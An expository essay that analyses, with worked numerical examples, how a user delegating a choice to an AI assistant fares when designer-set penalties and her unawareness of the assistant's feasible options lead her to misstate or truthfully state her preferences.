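# Delegating a choice to an assistant without knowing which options it can produce

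## Delegating a choice by stating preferences

A person who asks an AI assistant for an email that is both funny and professional is delegating a choice. Many emails would answer the request, ranging from nearly all jokes to businesslike with one light remark. The assistant writes one, and the person decides whether to use it. She knows what she wants from the email, but she has to word her request without knowing which mixtures of humour and formality the assistant can write.

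People delegated choices this way long before AI. Companies leave purchasing to procurement managers, and small investors take the advice of financial experts. According to *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024), the expert in such cases often knows more about both which options exist and how good each one is. Online search is now moving the same way. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from typing keywords and reading a ranked list of links to giving an agent a goal in ordinary language and getting back a recommendation or a finished decision. A list of links shows the user a range of options, which she doesn't see if the agent returns only one result.

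This matters because the best request can depend on which options the assistant can produce. That happens when the assistant's design biases it toward some options, or when the user can describe her wishes only roughly. A user who is wrong about the options may then make the wrong request, even if she knows her own preferences perfectly and the assistant works exactly as designed.

### The model

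Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, set this problem out as a model of delegated search. It is one part of a wider proposal. Economists had mostly treated AI as a technology that lowers costs or refines the information people act on, and Immorlica and her co-authors argue that generative AI is increasingly worth modelling as an economic agent, with information and preferences that may differ from the user's. The model needs only a few objects:

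- The option space, Γ, contains everything the user can conceive of or be shown, whether or not anyone can produce it. In the example it contains every email, good or bad.
- The feasible set, X, contains the options in Γ that the assistant can actually produce.
- The true preferences, u, give the utility u(x) that the user gets from each option x.
- The stated preferences, u′, are the utility function that the user communicates. They may differ from u.
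- The expressible preferences, U, are all the utility functions that the user is able to communicate, so u′ has to come from U.
- The penalty, γ, is a fixed amount γ(x) for each option, which the assistant subtracts from the option's stated value before it chooses. The designer sets it. A developer might, for instance, put a penalty on jokes that could offend a colleague.

The user moves first and chooses a statement u′ from U. The assistant then looks only at the options in X and returns the one with the highest value of

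u′(x) − γ(x).

The user sees that option and can accept or veto it. If she accepts, she gets its true utility, u(x), without the penalty. She can veto an email that is worse than no email, but she can't choose a better email that the assistant could have written, because she never sees it.

Suppose an assistant books flights and can get either a nonstop flight, which the user values at 10, or a flight with one stop, which she values at 7. The designer has put a penalty of 4 on the nonstop flight and none on the other. If the user states her true values, the assistant scores the nonstop flight at 10 − 4 = 6 and the other at 7, so it books the flight with a stop. If she instead claims that the nonstop flight is worth 12 to her, the assistant scores it at 12 − 4 = 8, which is more than 7, and books it. No statement could get her more than 10, so this exaggeration is an informed statement, meaning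 one that would serve her best if she knew the feasible set. Her loss from telling the truth is the true utility she would have had under the informed statement minus the true utility she got, or 10 − 7 = 3.

The assistant's choice depends only on the differences between the values the user states, so adding the same amount to every value changes nothing. The values she states for options outside X have no effect, because the assistant never compares those options. She might therefore carefully and accurately value a thousand emails that the assistant cannot write but be careless about the three it can, and she has no way to notice, because she doesn't know which emails those three are.

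She doesn't need to know X if the penalty is zero everywhere and U contains her true preferences, u. She can then state u, and the assistant will return the option in X that she likes best. If there is a penalty, or if U is too narrow to contain u, she may not get that option.

### What the user knows

The assistant knows X and receives u′, while the user knows u but may not know X. According to Immorlica and colleagues, a user may recognise a good option "when they see it" but be unable to search for it herself. For example, someone who could not have written the right opening line for an awkward email can recognise it at once on the screen. This is why Γ includes options that she could not come up with herself but can be shown, and why it makes sense to give her a utility for emails she could not have described beforehand.

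However, "not knowing X" covers several different conditions. One is a firm but false belief. Suppose the user tried an earlier version of the assistant, got either slapstick or stiff business prose, and is now certain that it cannot blend the two, although the current version can. She can easily picture a blended email and say how much she would like one, but she doesn't consider it when deciding what to ask for.

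Suppose the assistant could write the email as a mock invoice, with the favour she needs listed as an outstanding item. This has never crossed her mind, so she has no opinion about whether it is possible or likely. Economists would say she is unaware of the option. She can't ask for it or rule it out, though she might be delighted if it appeared.

A more careful user might hold a prior over the option set, meaning a probability for each set of options the assistant may be able to produce. For example, she might assign 70% to a set that includes blended emails and 30% to a set with only the two extremes. She can then judge a request by how well it would do with each set, weighted by that set's probability.

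The user with the firm wrong belief is an extreme case in this last framework, because her prior puts all its weight on one set, and that set is wrong. Modeling the unaware user as someone who gives mock invoices a probability of zero doesn't quite work, for reasons economists have studied for decades.

### Why unawareness is more than a probability of zero

*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes between lacking information and lacking a conception. Someone who lacks information does not know which of several events occurred, while someone who lacks a conception may never have thought of the event.

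Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, distinguishes being unaware of an event from assigning it a probability of zero. A person who assigns an event zero probability has it in mind, so she assigns its negation a probability of one and would gladly bet on the negation. A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation and can bet on neither. Li concedes that this difference is hard to test by offering bets, because the offer itself brings the event to mind. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes unawareness in terms of choice. For someone unaware of an event, both the event and its negation are null, which roughly means that neither affects what she chooses.

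Li observes that a model built on zero probabilities has to represent an unforeseen option as a dominated one, meaning an option that is on the person's list but never worth choosing. In the email example, this would mean that the user considered asking for a mock invoice and decided there was no point, when in fact the user never thought of it.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, had already shown that the problem is more basic than assigning probabilities. Economists usually represent knowledge with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel and his co-authors asked how such a model would have to represent unawareness. They used an example that the economist Oliver Hart had encountered when planning his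 own house. A man signs a building contract without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wants it. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know.

They proposed three conditions. First, if a person is unaware of an event, she does not know it, and she does not know that she does not know it. Second, she never knows, of any specific event, that she is unaware of it. Third, if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. Combined with the usual assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, these conditions rule out unawareness altogether, even though each seems harmless on its own.

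Schipper's 2014 survey gives a short version of the proof. Suppose that in some state the user is unaware of mock invoices, and call this fact N.

1. By the third condition, she is unaware of N.
2. By the first condition, applied to N, she does not know that she does not know N.
3. By the second condition, she does not know N in any state at all. "She does not know N" is therefore true in every state.
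4. People know whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she does not know N. This contradicts step 2.

Informally, the contradiction arises because the standard model assumes that the person has the complete list of states and understands it, whereas a person who is unaware of something doesn't have the complete list. Researchers still dispute how widely the result applies. Later work avoids the contradiction by slightly weakening one of the conditions, and some philosophers hold that ordinary state spaces can represent certain kinds of awareness.

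Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoided the problem differently, by replacing the single list with many, called spaces, ordered by how rich a vocabulary each one uses. Whether the assistant writes mock invoices can be expressed in the richest space but not in a poorer one. The true state of the world lies in the rich space, but the unaware user considers possible only states in the poorer one, so she can consider neither the event nor its negation. The construction also lets one party reason about what another has not thought of. In their main example, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. An assistant whose user has never thought of some of its options is in a similar position to either of them.

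Most of this literature deals with unforeseen events. Auster and Pavoni extend the idea to unforeseen actions, which is closer to the user's problem. They assume that a person who is unaware of an action cannot name it and so cannot permit it. In the terms used here, a user's unawareness may narrow U as well as distort her picture of X.

When a user with a prior finds out what the assistant can produce, she updates in the ordinary way, moving probability among possibilities she already had. An unaware user has to add a new possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by Karni and Vierø, treats new actions and new consequences as expansions of a decision maker's universe. It distinguishes these from a newly discovered link between an action and a consequence she already had in mind, which can give weight to an event she had previously treated as null. Under its rule for revising beliefs, the relative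 likelihoods of the old possibilities stay the same. For example, a user might give 60% to "it writes only jokes well" and 40% to "it writes only formal prose well", and then see a mock invoice. If she now gives half her probability to a new possibility, that it does this kind of thing well, the old ones fall to 30% and 20%, still in a ratio of three to two. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

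It is not obvious that the ratio should hold. In an example from Li, an urn contains red, black and white balls, and a man called Alex is unaware of the red ones because he is colour-blind and they look black to him. When he learns that what he called "black" covered two colours, he puts less weight on black but the same weight on white. The email user could be in the same position if she had always thought of mock invoices as a sort of joke. She might then cut "only jokes" from 60% to 35%, give the other 25% to the new possibility and leave "only formal prose" at 40%. Whether the ratio should hold seems to depend on why she was unaware of the new possibility.

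A person can also suspect that she is missing something without knowing what. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) models a decision maker who has a belief about how likely she is to discover consequences she can't now imagine, and who assigns them a utility even though they may not exist. This is compatible with the second condition above, which rules out only her knowing which specific event she is missing. Many people who use AI assistants probably expect to be surprised but can't say by what. Such a user can't name the missing option in a request, but she has a reason to ask for examples before she commits.

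### How the email example treats the user

Immorlica and colleagues describe their email example as a case of unawareness but model it as a wrong belief. The user chooses the statement that would be best if X contained only the options she has in mind, and the model assigns a utility to the missing mixtures as it does to every other email.

This is a reasonable shortcut for a single request. Li distinguishes neglecting an issue from partial unawareness, in which a person tacitly assumes that the issue is settled one way. Bob, who is betting on rain and has never thought about earthquakes, may be betting as if there will be no earthquake. The email user likewise acts as if the mixtures she has thought of were the only options. Li shows that a model with zero probabilities can always reproduce such choices, but this is easy because the model doesn't restrict how beliefs before and after the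 discovery relate to each other.

The shortcut is less safe for what the user says about the options she leaves out. If she believes that the assistant can't write blended emails, she can still state a value for them. She expects that value not to affect the outcome, so she loses nothing by stating the true one in case she is wrong. A user who is unaware of an option has no value to state for it, but her words may still imply one. For example, "funny but professional" implies a ranking of mock invoices against the other options, whether or not she has ever pictured one, and the assistant will act on that ranking.

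## Why a user who knows the options still misstates her preferences

Even a user who knows exactly which emails the assistant can write may do better by misstating what she wants. If she is honest, the penalty can make the assistant choose an email other than the one she likes best.

### The advantage of speaking first

When the user knows X, the model is a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, moves first and can't take the move back. The other, the follower, sees that move and then does whatever is best by the follower's own standard, so the leader can work out the follower's response to every possible move before making one.

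Here the user leads by making a statement, and the assistant follows by returning an option. Write x(u′) for the option that it returns when she states u′. Her best plan is then to:

1. Work out x(u′) for each statement u′ that she is able to make.
2. Work out how much each of those options is really worth to her, which is u(x(u′)).
3. Make the statement that leads to the highest value.

She uses her true preferences only at step 2, to judge the results. She therefore states them truthfully only if doing so happens to lead to the best option.

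In the model, the user faces no penalty for misstating her preferences, because her utility depends on the email she gets and not on what she said to get it. The assistant also accepts what she says as true, without allowing for the chance that she is exaggerating.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica et al.) describes the user's and the assistant's preferences as partially aligned. How closely they align depends on how much the penalty varies between options. A penalty of 4 on every flight would leave the assistant's ranking unchanged. The user has a reason to misstate her preferences because the penalty is larger on some options than on others.

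### The two-option email

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* illustrates this with emails scored from 0 to 1 for humour and for professionalism. At first, the assistant can write only two emails, a funny one that scores (1, 0) and a professional one that scores (0, 1). The designer wants the assistant to play down humour unless the user asks for it, so the funny email carries a penalty of 0.2 and the professional one none.

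The user's preferences are a pair of weights, h for humour and p for professionalism. An email is worth h times its humour score plus p times its professionalism score, so the funny email is worth h to her and the professional one is worth p. Neither weight can be negative, and the pair must be a unit vector (h² + p² = 1). The user can therefore say how much she cares about humour relative to professionalism, but she can't raise both weights at once.

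Suppose she states the weights h′ and p′. The assistant scores the funny email at h′ − 0.2 and the professional one at p′. The two scores are equal when

h′ − 0.2 = √(1 − h′²).

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives h′² − 0.2h′ − 0.48 = 0, and the only positive solution is h′ = 0.8. There, p′ is 0.6 and both emails score 0.6. She gets the funny email if she states a humour weight above 0.8 and the professional email if she states one below 0.8.

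Her own switching point is lower. She prefers the funny email when h is larger than p, that is, when h is above 1/√2 (about 0.707). A user whose true humour weight is between 0.707 and 0.8 therefore prefers the funny email but gets the professional one if she reports her weight honestly.

Suppose a user's true humour weight is 0.79, so her professionalism weight is about 0.613. If she tells the truth, the assistant scores the funny email at 0.79 − 0.2 = 0.59 and the professional one at 0.613, so it returns the professional email, which is worth 0.613 to her. If she claims a humour weight of 0.85 instead, her stated professionalism weight falls to about 0.527. The assistant then scores the funny email at 0.65 and the professional one at 0.527, so it returns the funny email, which is worth 0.79 to her. She therefore loses 0.79 − 0.613, or about 0.177, by telling the truth.

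Any claim above 0.8 gets her the same email, so she could also have claimed 0.81 or 1. How much she exaggerates starts to matter once the assistant can also write emails that blend the two qualities.

Honesty is most costly for a user just below the threshold. Her loss there approaches 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is exactly the penalty on the funny email. This is an instance of a general limit. Suppose an honest user gets option a although she would have preferred option b. The assistant chose a because u(a) − γ(a) was at least as large as u(b) − γ(b). Rearranging this gives

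u(b) − u(a) ≤ γ(b) − γ(a).

So a user who reports honestly never loses more than the difference between the two penalties. In the flight example from the previous section, the honest traveller lost 3 and the penalties differed by 4. The limit holds for every feasible set, provided the user can state u. If the penalties are small, a user who doesn't want to strategize loses very little by telling the truth, whether or not she knows the options.

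### A statement that works for every feasible set

The user with the weight of 0.79 knew that there were only two emails, and she only had to tip the balance between them. There is a more general method for a user who knows the penalty on every option and can state any utility function she likes. She states

u′ = u + γ.

In other words, she adds to each option's value the same amount that the assistant is going to subtract. The assistant then scores every option x at

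u′(x) − γ(x) = u(x) + γ(x) − γ(x) = u(x).

The penalty has cancelled out, so the assistant ranks the options exactly as she does. It returns the option in X that she likes best, and no other statement could get her a better one.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* states this result in a footnote under three conditions: the user knows γ perfectly, she knows X perfectly, and U contains every possible utility function on Γ. The condition on X is unnecessary, because the calculation treats each option separately and comes out the same whether or not that option is feasible. X matters only when the assistant looks for the highest score, and the assistant knows X. A user who states u + γ therefore gets her best feasible option even if she doesn't know which options are feasible.

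The flight example shows the difference between this statement and an ordinary exaggeration. The traveller values the nonstop flight at 10 and the flight with a stop at 7, and the nonstop flight carries a penalty of 4. Suppose the assistant may also be able to get her a third flight that has no penalty and is worth either 9 or 11 to her. She states the true value of every flight without a penalty, so she only has to decide what value to claim for the nonstop flight. The table gives the true value of the flight she ends up with.

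| Value she claims for the nonstop flight | Only the two flights | Plus a flight worth 9 | Plus a flight worth 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 14 (the truth plus the penalty) | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A claim of 12 is enough to beat the flight with a stop, but it is too weak if the assistant can also get the flight worth 9. A claim of 20 is too strong if there is a flight worth 11, because the assistant then books the nonstop flight instead of that better one. Only the claim of 14 gets her the best flight in all three columns, and she can work it out without knowing which column applies.

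Knowing X still helps her, because she then needs to know less about everything else. If she is sure there are only two flights, a rough idea of the penalty is enough, since any claim above 11 will work. Otherwise, she needs to know the penalty accurately.

She also has to be able to make a suitable statement, so U must contain at least one u′ for which u′ − γ ranks the options in the same order as u. Any such statement works on every feasible set. One is u + γ, and another is 2u + γ, which doubles her true values before adding the penalties.

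Whether U contains one depends on how the penalty is built. Suppose the email user can state only her two weights, and the designer sets the penalty at 0.2 times the humour score for every email. The user whose true weights are 0.79 for humour and 0.613 for the other quality can offset this by stating weights of about 0.86 and 0.51. Subtracting the penalty leaves 0.66 and 0.51, which are in the same proportion as her true weights, so she gets her favourite email from any set.

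Now suppose the designer penalises only jokes about the recipient's job. To offset that penalty, the user would need to raise the stated value of those emails and no others. But raising her weight on humour raises the stated value of every funny email, including those with no penalty. No pair of weights solves this problem. The penalties in the four-option version of the email example are similarly uneven.

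Not knowing the options therefore harms a user only if she doesn't know the penalties well enough to offset them, or can't express a statement that offsets them. An unaware user is likely to have both problems, since she can't know the penalty on an option she has never thought of, or single that option out in her statement.

### Penalties that no statement can overcome

The model allows the designer to make an option's penalty infinite. The user can't cancel an infinite penalty by adding it back, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. Whatever finite value she states for the option, the assistant will score it below every option with a finite penalty and won't return it, so it is simpler to treat the option as removed from X.

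The cancelling argument still applies to the remaining options. The user adds back the finite penalties and gets the best of those options, without needing to know which ones the designer has removed. A strict limit of this kind can rule out a good email, but it gives her no reason to misstate her preferences, because no misstatement would make that email available.

A finite penalty can shut out an option too if the user's means of expression are narrow. In the two-option example, the strongest possible request for humour gives it a weight of 1 and gives professionalism a weight of 0. The funny email then scores 1 − γ and the professional one scores 0, so a penalty above 1 excludes the funny email as surely as an infinite one would. For a penalty γ between 0 and 1, the threshold for the stated humour weight is

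(γ + √(2 − γ²)) / 2.

This comes to about 0.71 with no penalty, 0.8 with a penalty of 0.2, about 0.91 with a penalty of 0.5, and 1 with a penalty of 1. A user who has only two weights to work with can't lift a penalty, though a designer may think of it as a default that she can lift.

### Where penalties come from

According to *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, an assistant's built-in preferences come from its training, its fine-tuning and the software that developers build around it. The largest developers publish rules for how their assistants should behave, including defaults a user can change and limits she can't, but no developer publishes a list of numerical penalties.

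OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its rules in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). From highest to lowest, they are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users can't override root or system rules. Most root rules are prohibitions, such as those on catastrophic risks and direct physical harm, and in the model they carry infinite penalties. Guidelines are much weaker. A user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, even without mentioning it. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, but its summary of the changes lists none to these levels.

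Some defaults are harder to override than guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style can change with the context of a request, while truthfulness and objectivity give way only to an explicit instruction. This is roughly the difference between a small penalty and a larger one. The match isn't exact, because a guideline stops applying once the user overrides it, whereas the penalty in the model always remains. But the effect on the user is much the same, because a weak request leaves the default in place and a strong enough one overcomes it.

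Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has a similar structure. It sets a few hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons. Below these are defaults, which operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust within Anthropic's limits. Users can adjust them further within the operator's limits. Anthropic also asks for more caution towards requests to unlock unusual behaviour than towards requests to be more conservative. For example, if a user's message includes an instruction not to curse that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude can comply. If the supposed operator text instead permits something Claude wouldn't normally do for a user, Claude should be wary. The email example has the same imbalance, because only the funny email is penalised.

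These defaults can suit users. OpenAI describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. Someone who asks for an email to her bank without mentioning jokes probably doesn't want any. Problems arise when a user has a preference but words it too mildly to override the default.

She would have to know how strong a default is to offset it precisely, and she usually can't find out. One reason is that the operator may have added its own instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, even if a customer asks. Anthropic also tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see such instructions. Anthropic does want Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't explain why, which would reveal an option that the operator has ruled out completely. But this would do less to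 reveal a mild instruction to keep things formal, because Claude would still write the email and the user would see nothing missing.

The published rules are also only an approximate guide to what the assistant does. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and can also teach the model things nobody intended.

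Defaults also change over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 22, 2026, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, more conversational. On February 10, it updated the model again and told users to expect more measured and grounded replies. A user who had learned in January how strongly to ask for a relaxed tone may have had to relearn it after the February update.

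The best wording may differ between models for similar reasons. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), an independent log of changes to OpenAI's documentation, records that in July 2026 the company replaced its general page of prompting guidance with separate guides for individual models. This is weak evidence about penalties, though, because differences in what the models can do could by themselves call for different prompts.

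The other requirement is that the user can express what she needs to. An ordinary written request can express much more than two weights can, but some controls people use are closer to the weights. According to the OpenAI notes, ChatGPT has settings for base style and tone, warmth, and emoji use. A user who turns up the warmth because her cover letters sound stiff can't use that setting to limit the change to cover letters.

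### Do people state preferences strategically?

The best evidence comes from people using recommendation systems, where a person states her preferences through what she likes, skips or plays. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change this behaviour to suit the algorithm. They built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's taste in music.

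Participants first listened as they would on their usual music service. Before a second session, each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned what people like. The player's choice of songs didn't depend on the description, so the researchers could separate the effect of people's beliefs about the algorithm from the effect of the songs.

Participants who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it relied mainly on listening time. This alone doesn't show that anyone misstated a preference, because a person who truly likes a song may bother to press the button only once she believes that it counts. But the half of participants who expected recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure from the half who didn't, which suggests that they were trying to influence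 what they would get. Cen and colleagues also argue that the participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

The survey at the end of the study gives clearer cases of misstatement. Nearly half of the participants reported behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. Some said they ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it. This is a false statement in the model's sense, because the person acts as if she valued an option less than she does in order to get a better selection later. Others kept separate accounts for different moods or did some of their listening in a private browsing window. A sizeable share said they don't try to manipulate the algorithm. These answers are self-reported, so the true share who behave strategically could be higher or lower.

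Cen and colleagues also cite a model by Haupt and co-authors in which strategic users exaggerate how they differ from other people. The email user does much the same when she claims a humour weight of 0.85 instead of 0.79. The motive is arguably more direct with an assistant, because a person writes a request only to affect the response, whereas she may press "like" without thinking about the consequences. Still, we can't infer from an experiment with a music player how many people exaggerate in their prompts.

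The results also depend on what users believe about the algorithm. The participants responded to a description of it, and they would presumably have responded the same way to a false description. A user who thinks an assistant is much more reluctant to joke than it is will overstate her preference for jokes by too much, like the traveller who claimed 20 for the nonstop flight.

Misstating her preferences can also burden the user, which the email model leaves out. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies a Stackelberg game in which users again lead, but the follower is an algorithm that tries to keep them engaged for as long as possible. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she also likes a singer whose songs distract her. She can decide whether to start listening, but once she starts, impulse determines how long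 she continues.

Suppose a song by the singer keeps her listening for ten songs on average, and a calm one for five. If she accepts whatever the service offers, the service does better by offering the singer. To get calm songs instead, she has to accept the singer's songs less than half of the time, so that their average falls below five. Each time she refuses one, she gives up some enjoyment now for calmer music later. Shirali finds that only users who look far enough ahead will make this trade, and that the others end up following the algorithm's objective instead of their own. A button that lets a user signal her dislike with a small effort, such as one extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead she has to look.

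## What happens when the user is unaware of some options

The user with a true humour weight of 0.79 benefited from claiming 0.85 when the assistant could write only a funny email and a professional one. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* extends the example by letting the assistant also write two emails that she has never thought of, and the same exaggeration now makes her worse off.

One of the new emails is middling, scoring 2/3 for both humour and professionalism. The other has some wit and is as professional as the professional email, scoring 1/2 for humour and 1 for professionalism. The designer wants the assistant to avoid humour in professional emails, so the middling email gets a penalty of 0.25 and the witty one 0.35.

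| Email | Humour, professionalism | Penalty | True value to the user | Assistant's score if she is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.790 | 0.590 |
| Professional | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.613 | 0.613 |
| Middling | 2/3, 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.935 | 0.685 |
| Witty | 1/2, 1 | 0.35 | 1.008 | 0.658 |

She would like the witty email best. To see how she could get it, write h′ and p′ for the weights she states and find where the assistant switches from one email to the next:

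- The witty email overtakes the professional one when h′/2 + p′ − 0.35 = p′, which gives h′ = 0.70.
- The middling email overtakes the witty one when 2p′ − h′ = 0.6. Since the weights form a unit vector, this gives h′ ≈ 0.742.
- The funny email overtakes the middling one when 2p′ − h′ = 0.15, which gives h′ ≈ 0.862.

The next table shows what each statement gets her. Her loss is measured against the witty email, which is the best she can obtain.

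| Stated humour weight | Email returned | True value to the user | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Professional | 0.613 | 0.395 |
| 0.70 to 0.742 | Witty | 1.008 | 0 |
| 0.742 to 0.862 | Middling | 0.935 | 0.073 |
| Above 0.862 | Funny | 0.790 | 0.218 |

The paper gives the four emails, their penalties, the true weight of 0.79 and the switching point at about 0.74. The other switching points, the values and the losses aren't in it but follow from its numbers.

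### Exaggerating in the wrong direction

The paper suggests that a user who knows all four emails state a humour weight of 0.71, which is lower than her true weight and so understates how much she cares about humour. The unaware user wants the funny email and believes she must state a weight above 0.8 to get it, so she overstates how much she cares. Both users have the same preferences and face the same penalties, but they misstate their preferences in opposite directions.

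This happens because a misstatement has to help the email she wants against its closest rival. With two emails, she wants the funny one and its rival is the professional one, so claiming to value humour more helps. With four, she wants the witty email and its closest rival is the middling one, which has slightly more humour and much less professionalism. Claiming to value humour more now helps the rival, so she has to claim to value it less, but if she goes below 0.70, the professional email wins.

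Whether a user should overstate or understate her interest in humour also varies from user to user. Anyone whose true humour weight is above zero and below about 0.894 likes the witty email best, and stating a weight of 0.71 gets it for all of them. That is an overstatement for a user with a true weight of 0.6 and an understatement for one with a true weight of 0.8.

Suppose this second user is also unaware of the two blended emails. She prefers the professional email to the funny one and can get it by telling the truth, so she has no reason to misstate anything. The professional email is worth 0.8 to her, but the witty one would have been worth 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. She therefore loses 0.3 by telling the truth, more than the first user loses by exaggerating.

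How much a user exaggerates also matters, although she can't see why. If the first user claims 0.81, she gets the middling email and loses 0.073; if she claims 0.9, she gets the funny email and loses 0.218. She thinks the two claims are equally good because either would get her the funny email if there were only two emails.

The limit on an honest user's loss can be extended to cover exaggeration. Let d(x) = u′(x) − u(x) be the amount by which the user overstates option x. If she gets option a although she would have preferred option b, then

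u(b) − u(a) ≤ [γ(b) − γ(a)] + [d(a) − d(b)].

The first bracket is the most that an honest user can lose. The second is how much more the user overstated the option she got than the one she missed. The more she exaggerates in favour of the funny email, the more she could lose if a better email exists, so a user who suspects that her list is incomplete has some reason to exaggerate no more than she needs to. But this is only an upper limit on her loss, and here a misstatement in the right direction still gives her a better result than the truth.

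### What honesty gets her

If the first user states 0.79, she gets the middling email. She does as well as the mild exaggerator and better than the strong one, even though she hasn't tried to work out what the assistant can do.

The result is still odd, because the middling email is nobody's unique favourite. On a chart of humour against professionalism, it lies on the straight line between the funny email and the witty one, two-thirds of the way to the witty one. Values are weighted sums of the two scores, so whatever the user's weights are, the middling email's value is one-third of the funny email's value plus two-thirds of the witty email's. Because this is an average, at least one of the other two emails is always as good as the middling one.

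The assistant returns this compromise because of the penalties. Its own penalty is 0.25, while the same average of its neighbours' penalties is 0.30. That 0.05 advantage lets it win over a range of stated weights. If the designer raised its penalty to 0.30, it could never outscore both neighbours. Small differences in penalties can thus lead an assistant to return compromises that no user would pick from the full list.

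A richer way of stating preferences, such as a separate value for each email, wouldn't necessarily help, because offsetting only the penalties she knows about can be worse than offsetting none. She knows about only one, the 0.2 on the funny email. If she adds it back and the assistant takes the other emails at their true values, the funny email scores 0.79, the middling one 0.685 and the witty one 0.658. She gets the funny email, which is worth 0.79 to her. If she had stated her true values, she would have got the middling one, which is worth 0.935.

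### Why the mistake can last

A user who claims 0.9 expects the funny email, worth 0.79 to her, and gets it. The result fits her beliefs about the assistant, so she has no reason to change her request next time.

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, studies when playing a game corrects a player's incomplete picture of it. In his simplest example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of only two of the agent's three possible actions, and either would leave her better off than doing the job herself. She delegates, but the agent takes the third action because it is best for him, and she ends up with nothing. Having discovered that action, she does the job herself from then on.

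Schipper argues that behaviour before such a discovery shouldn't count as an equilibrium, because playing the game once changes how the principal sees it. He calls a game "self-confirming" only if sensible play leads to no further discoveries. The principal's initial view doesn't meet this condition, because acting on it leads to a discovery. If the email user exaggerates strongly, her view is self-confirming because the assistant never shows her anything new, so she can go on losing 0.218 on every email.

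A user who claims a weight of 0.81 does discover a new option, because she gets the middling email instead of the funny one. It is worth 0.935 to her, more than the 0.79 she expected. She now knows of three emails and likes the middling one best. She believes that stating any weight between about 0.721 and 0.862 will get it. Her true weight, 0.79, is in that range, so she can stop exaggerating and state it. She gets the middling email again, as she predicted, and never sees the witty one, which would appear only if she stated a weight between 0.721 and 0.742.

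Schipper shows that every game of this type has a process of discovery that ends in a self-confirming game, but the players may still not understand everything by then. He assumes that they do what seems best in the current round and don't experiment to benefit later ones. A user who tries several wordings out of curiosity could escape either position, but her own calculations give her no particular reason to try a lower humour weight.

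The middling email might at least make her suspicious. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal who is unaware of some types of agent she may face. If the agent makes her aware of more types, she must realise she had missed them, and she may suspect there are others. In that model, she can't act on the suspicion, and the best she can do is take into account every type she now knows of. The email user can do a little more, because she can ask for another draft, but she can't work out which statement would be best for emails she still hasn't imagined.

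### When the user is disappointed

With these four emails, the first user always gets at least the 0.79 she expected if she claims more than 0.8, but this is partly luck. Suppose the assistant can write a fifth email that scores 0.95 for humour and 0 for professionalism, and the designer has put no penalty on it. This email outscores the funny one whatever weight she states, because its stated value is at most 0.05 lower and it avoids a penalty of 0.2. It also beats the other three emails at any stated weight above about 0.733. If she claims more than 0.8, she therefore gets a slightly less funny email than she wanted, worth 0.95 × 0.79 ≈ 0.75 to her.

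In the inequality above, let b be the email she expected and a the one she got. She can be disappointed in this way only if a has a smaller penalty than b, or if her misstatement exaggerated how good a is relative to b. The middling email has a larger penalty than the funny one, and her exaggeration favoured the funny one, so the middling email could only be a pleasant surprise. The fifth email has no penalty, so it could be an unpleasant one.

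She can also be disappointed with the original four emails. Suppose she knows about the funny, professional and witty emails but not the middling one. She believes a weight of 0.79 will get her the witty email, so she reports her true weight and expects a value of 1.008. The assistant writes the middling email instead, which is worth 0.935. Knowing about the best email the assistant could write didn't prevent her disappointment, because she was unaware of an inferior one that it would choose over the best.

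She learns more from this outcome than from getting the email she expected. She may still be unsure what went wrong, because she might blame the difference on a bad draft. The model leaves out bad drafts, which real assistants do produce.

### When unawareness does harm

These cases suggest a general rule. Suppose the assistant really can write every email the user knows of, and she makes the statement that is best in her own picture. Leaving ties aside, she can suffer a loss in only two ways:

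- An email she doesn't know of wins under her statement and is worth less to her than the one she expected. The fifth email does this.
- A different statement would get her an email that she doesn't know of and that is worth more than the one she received. The witty email is an example.

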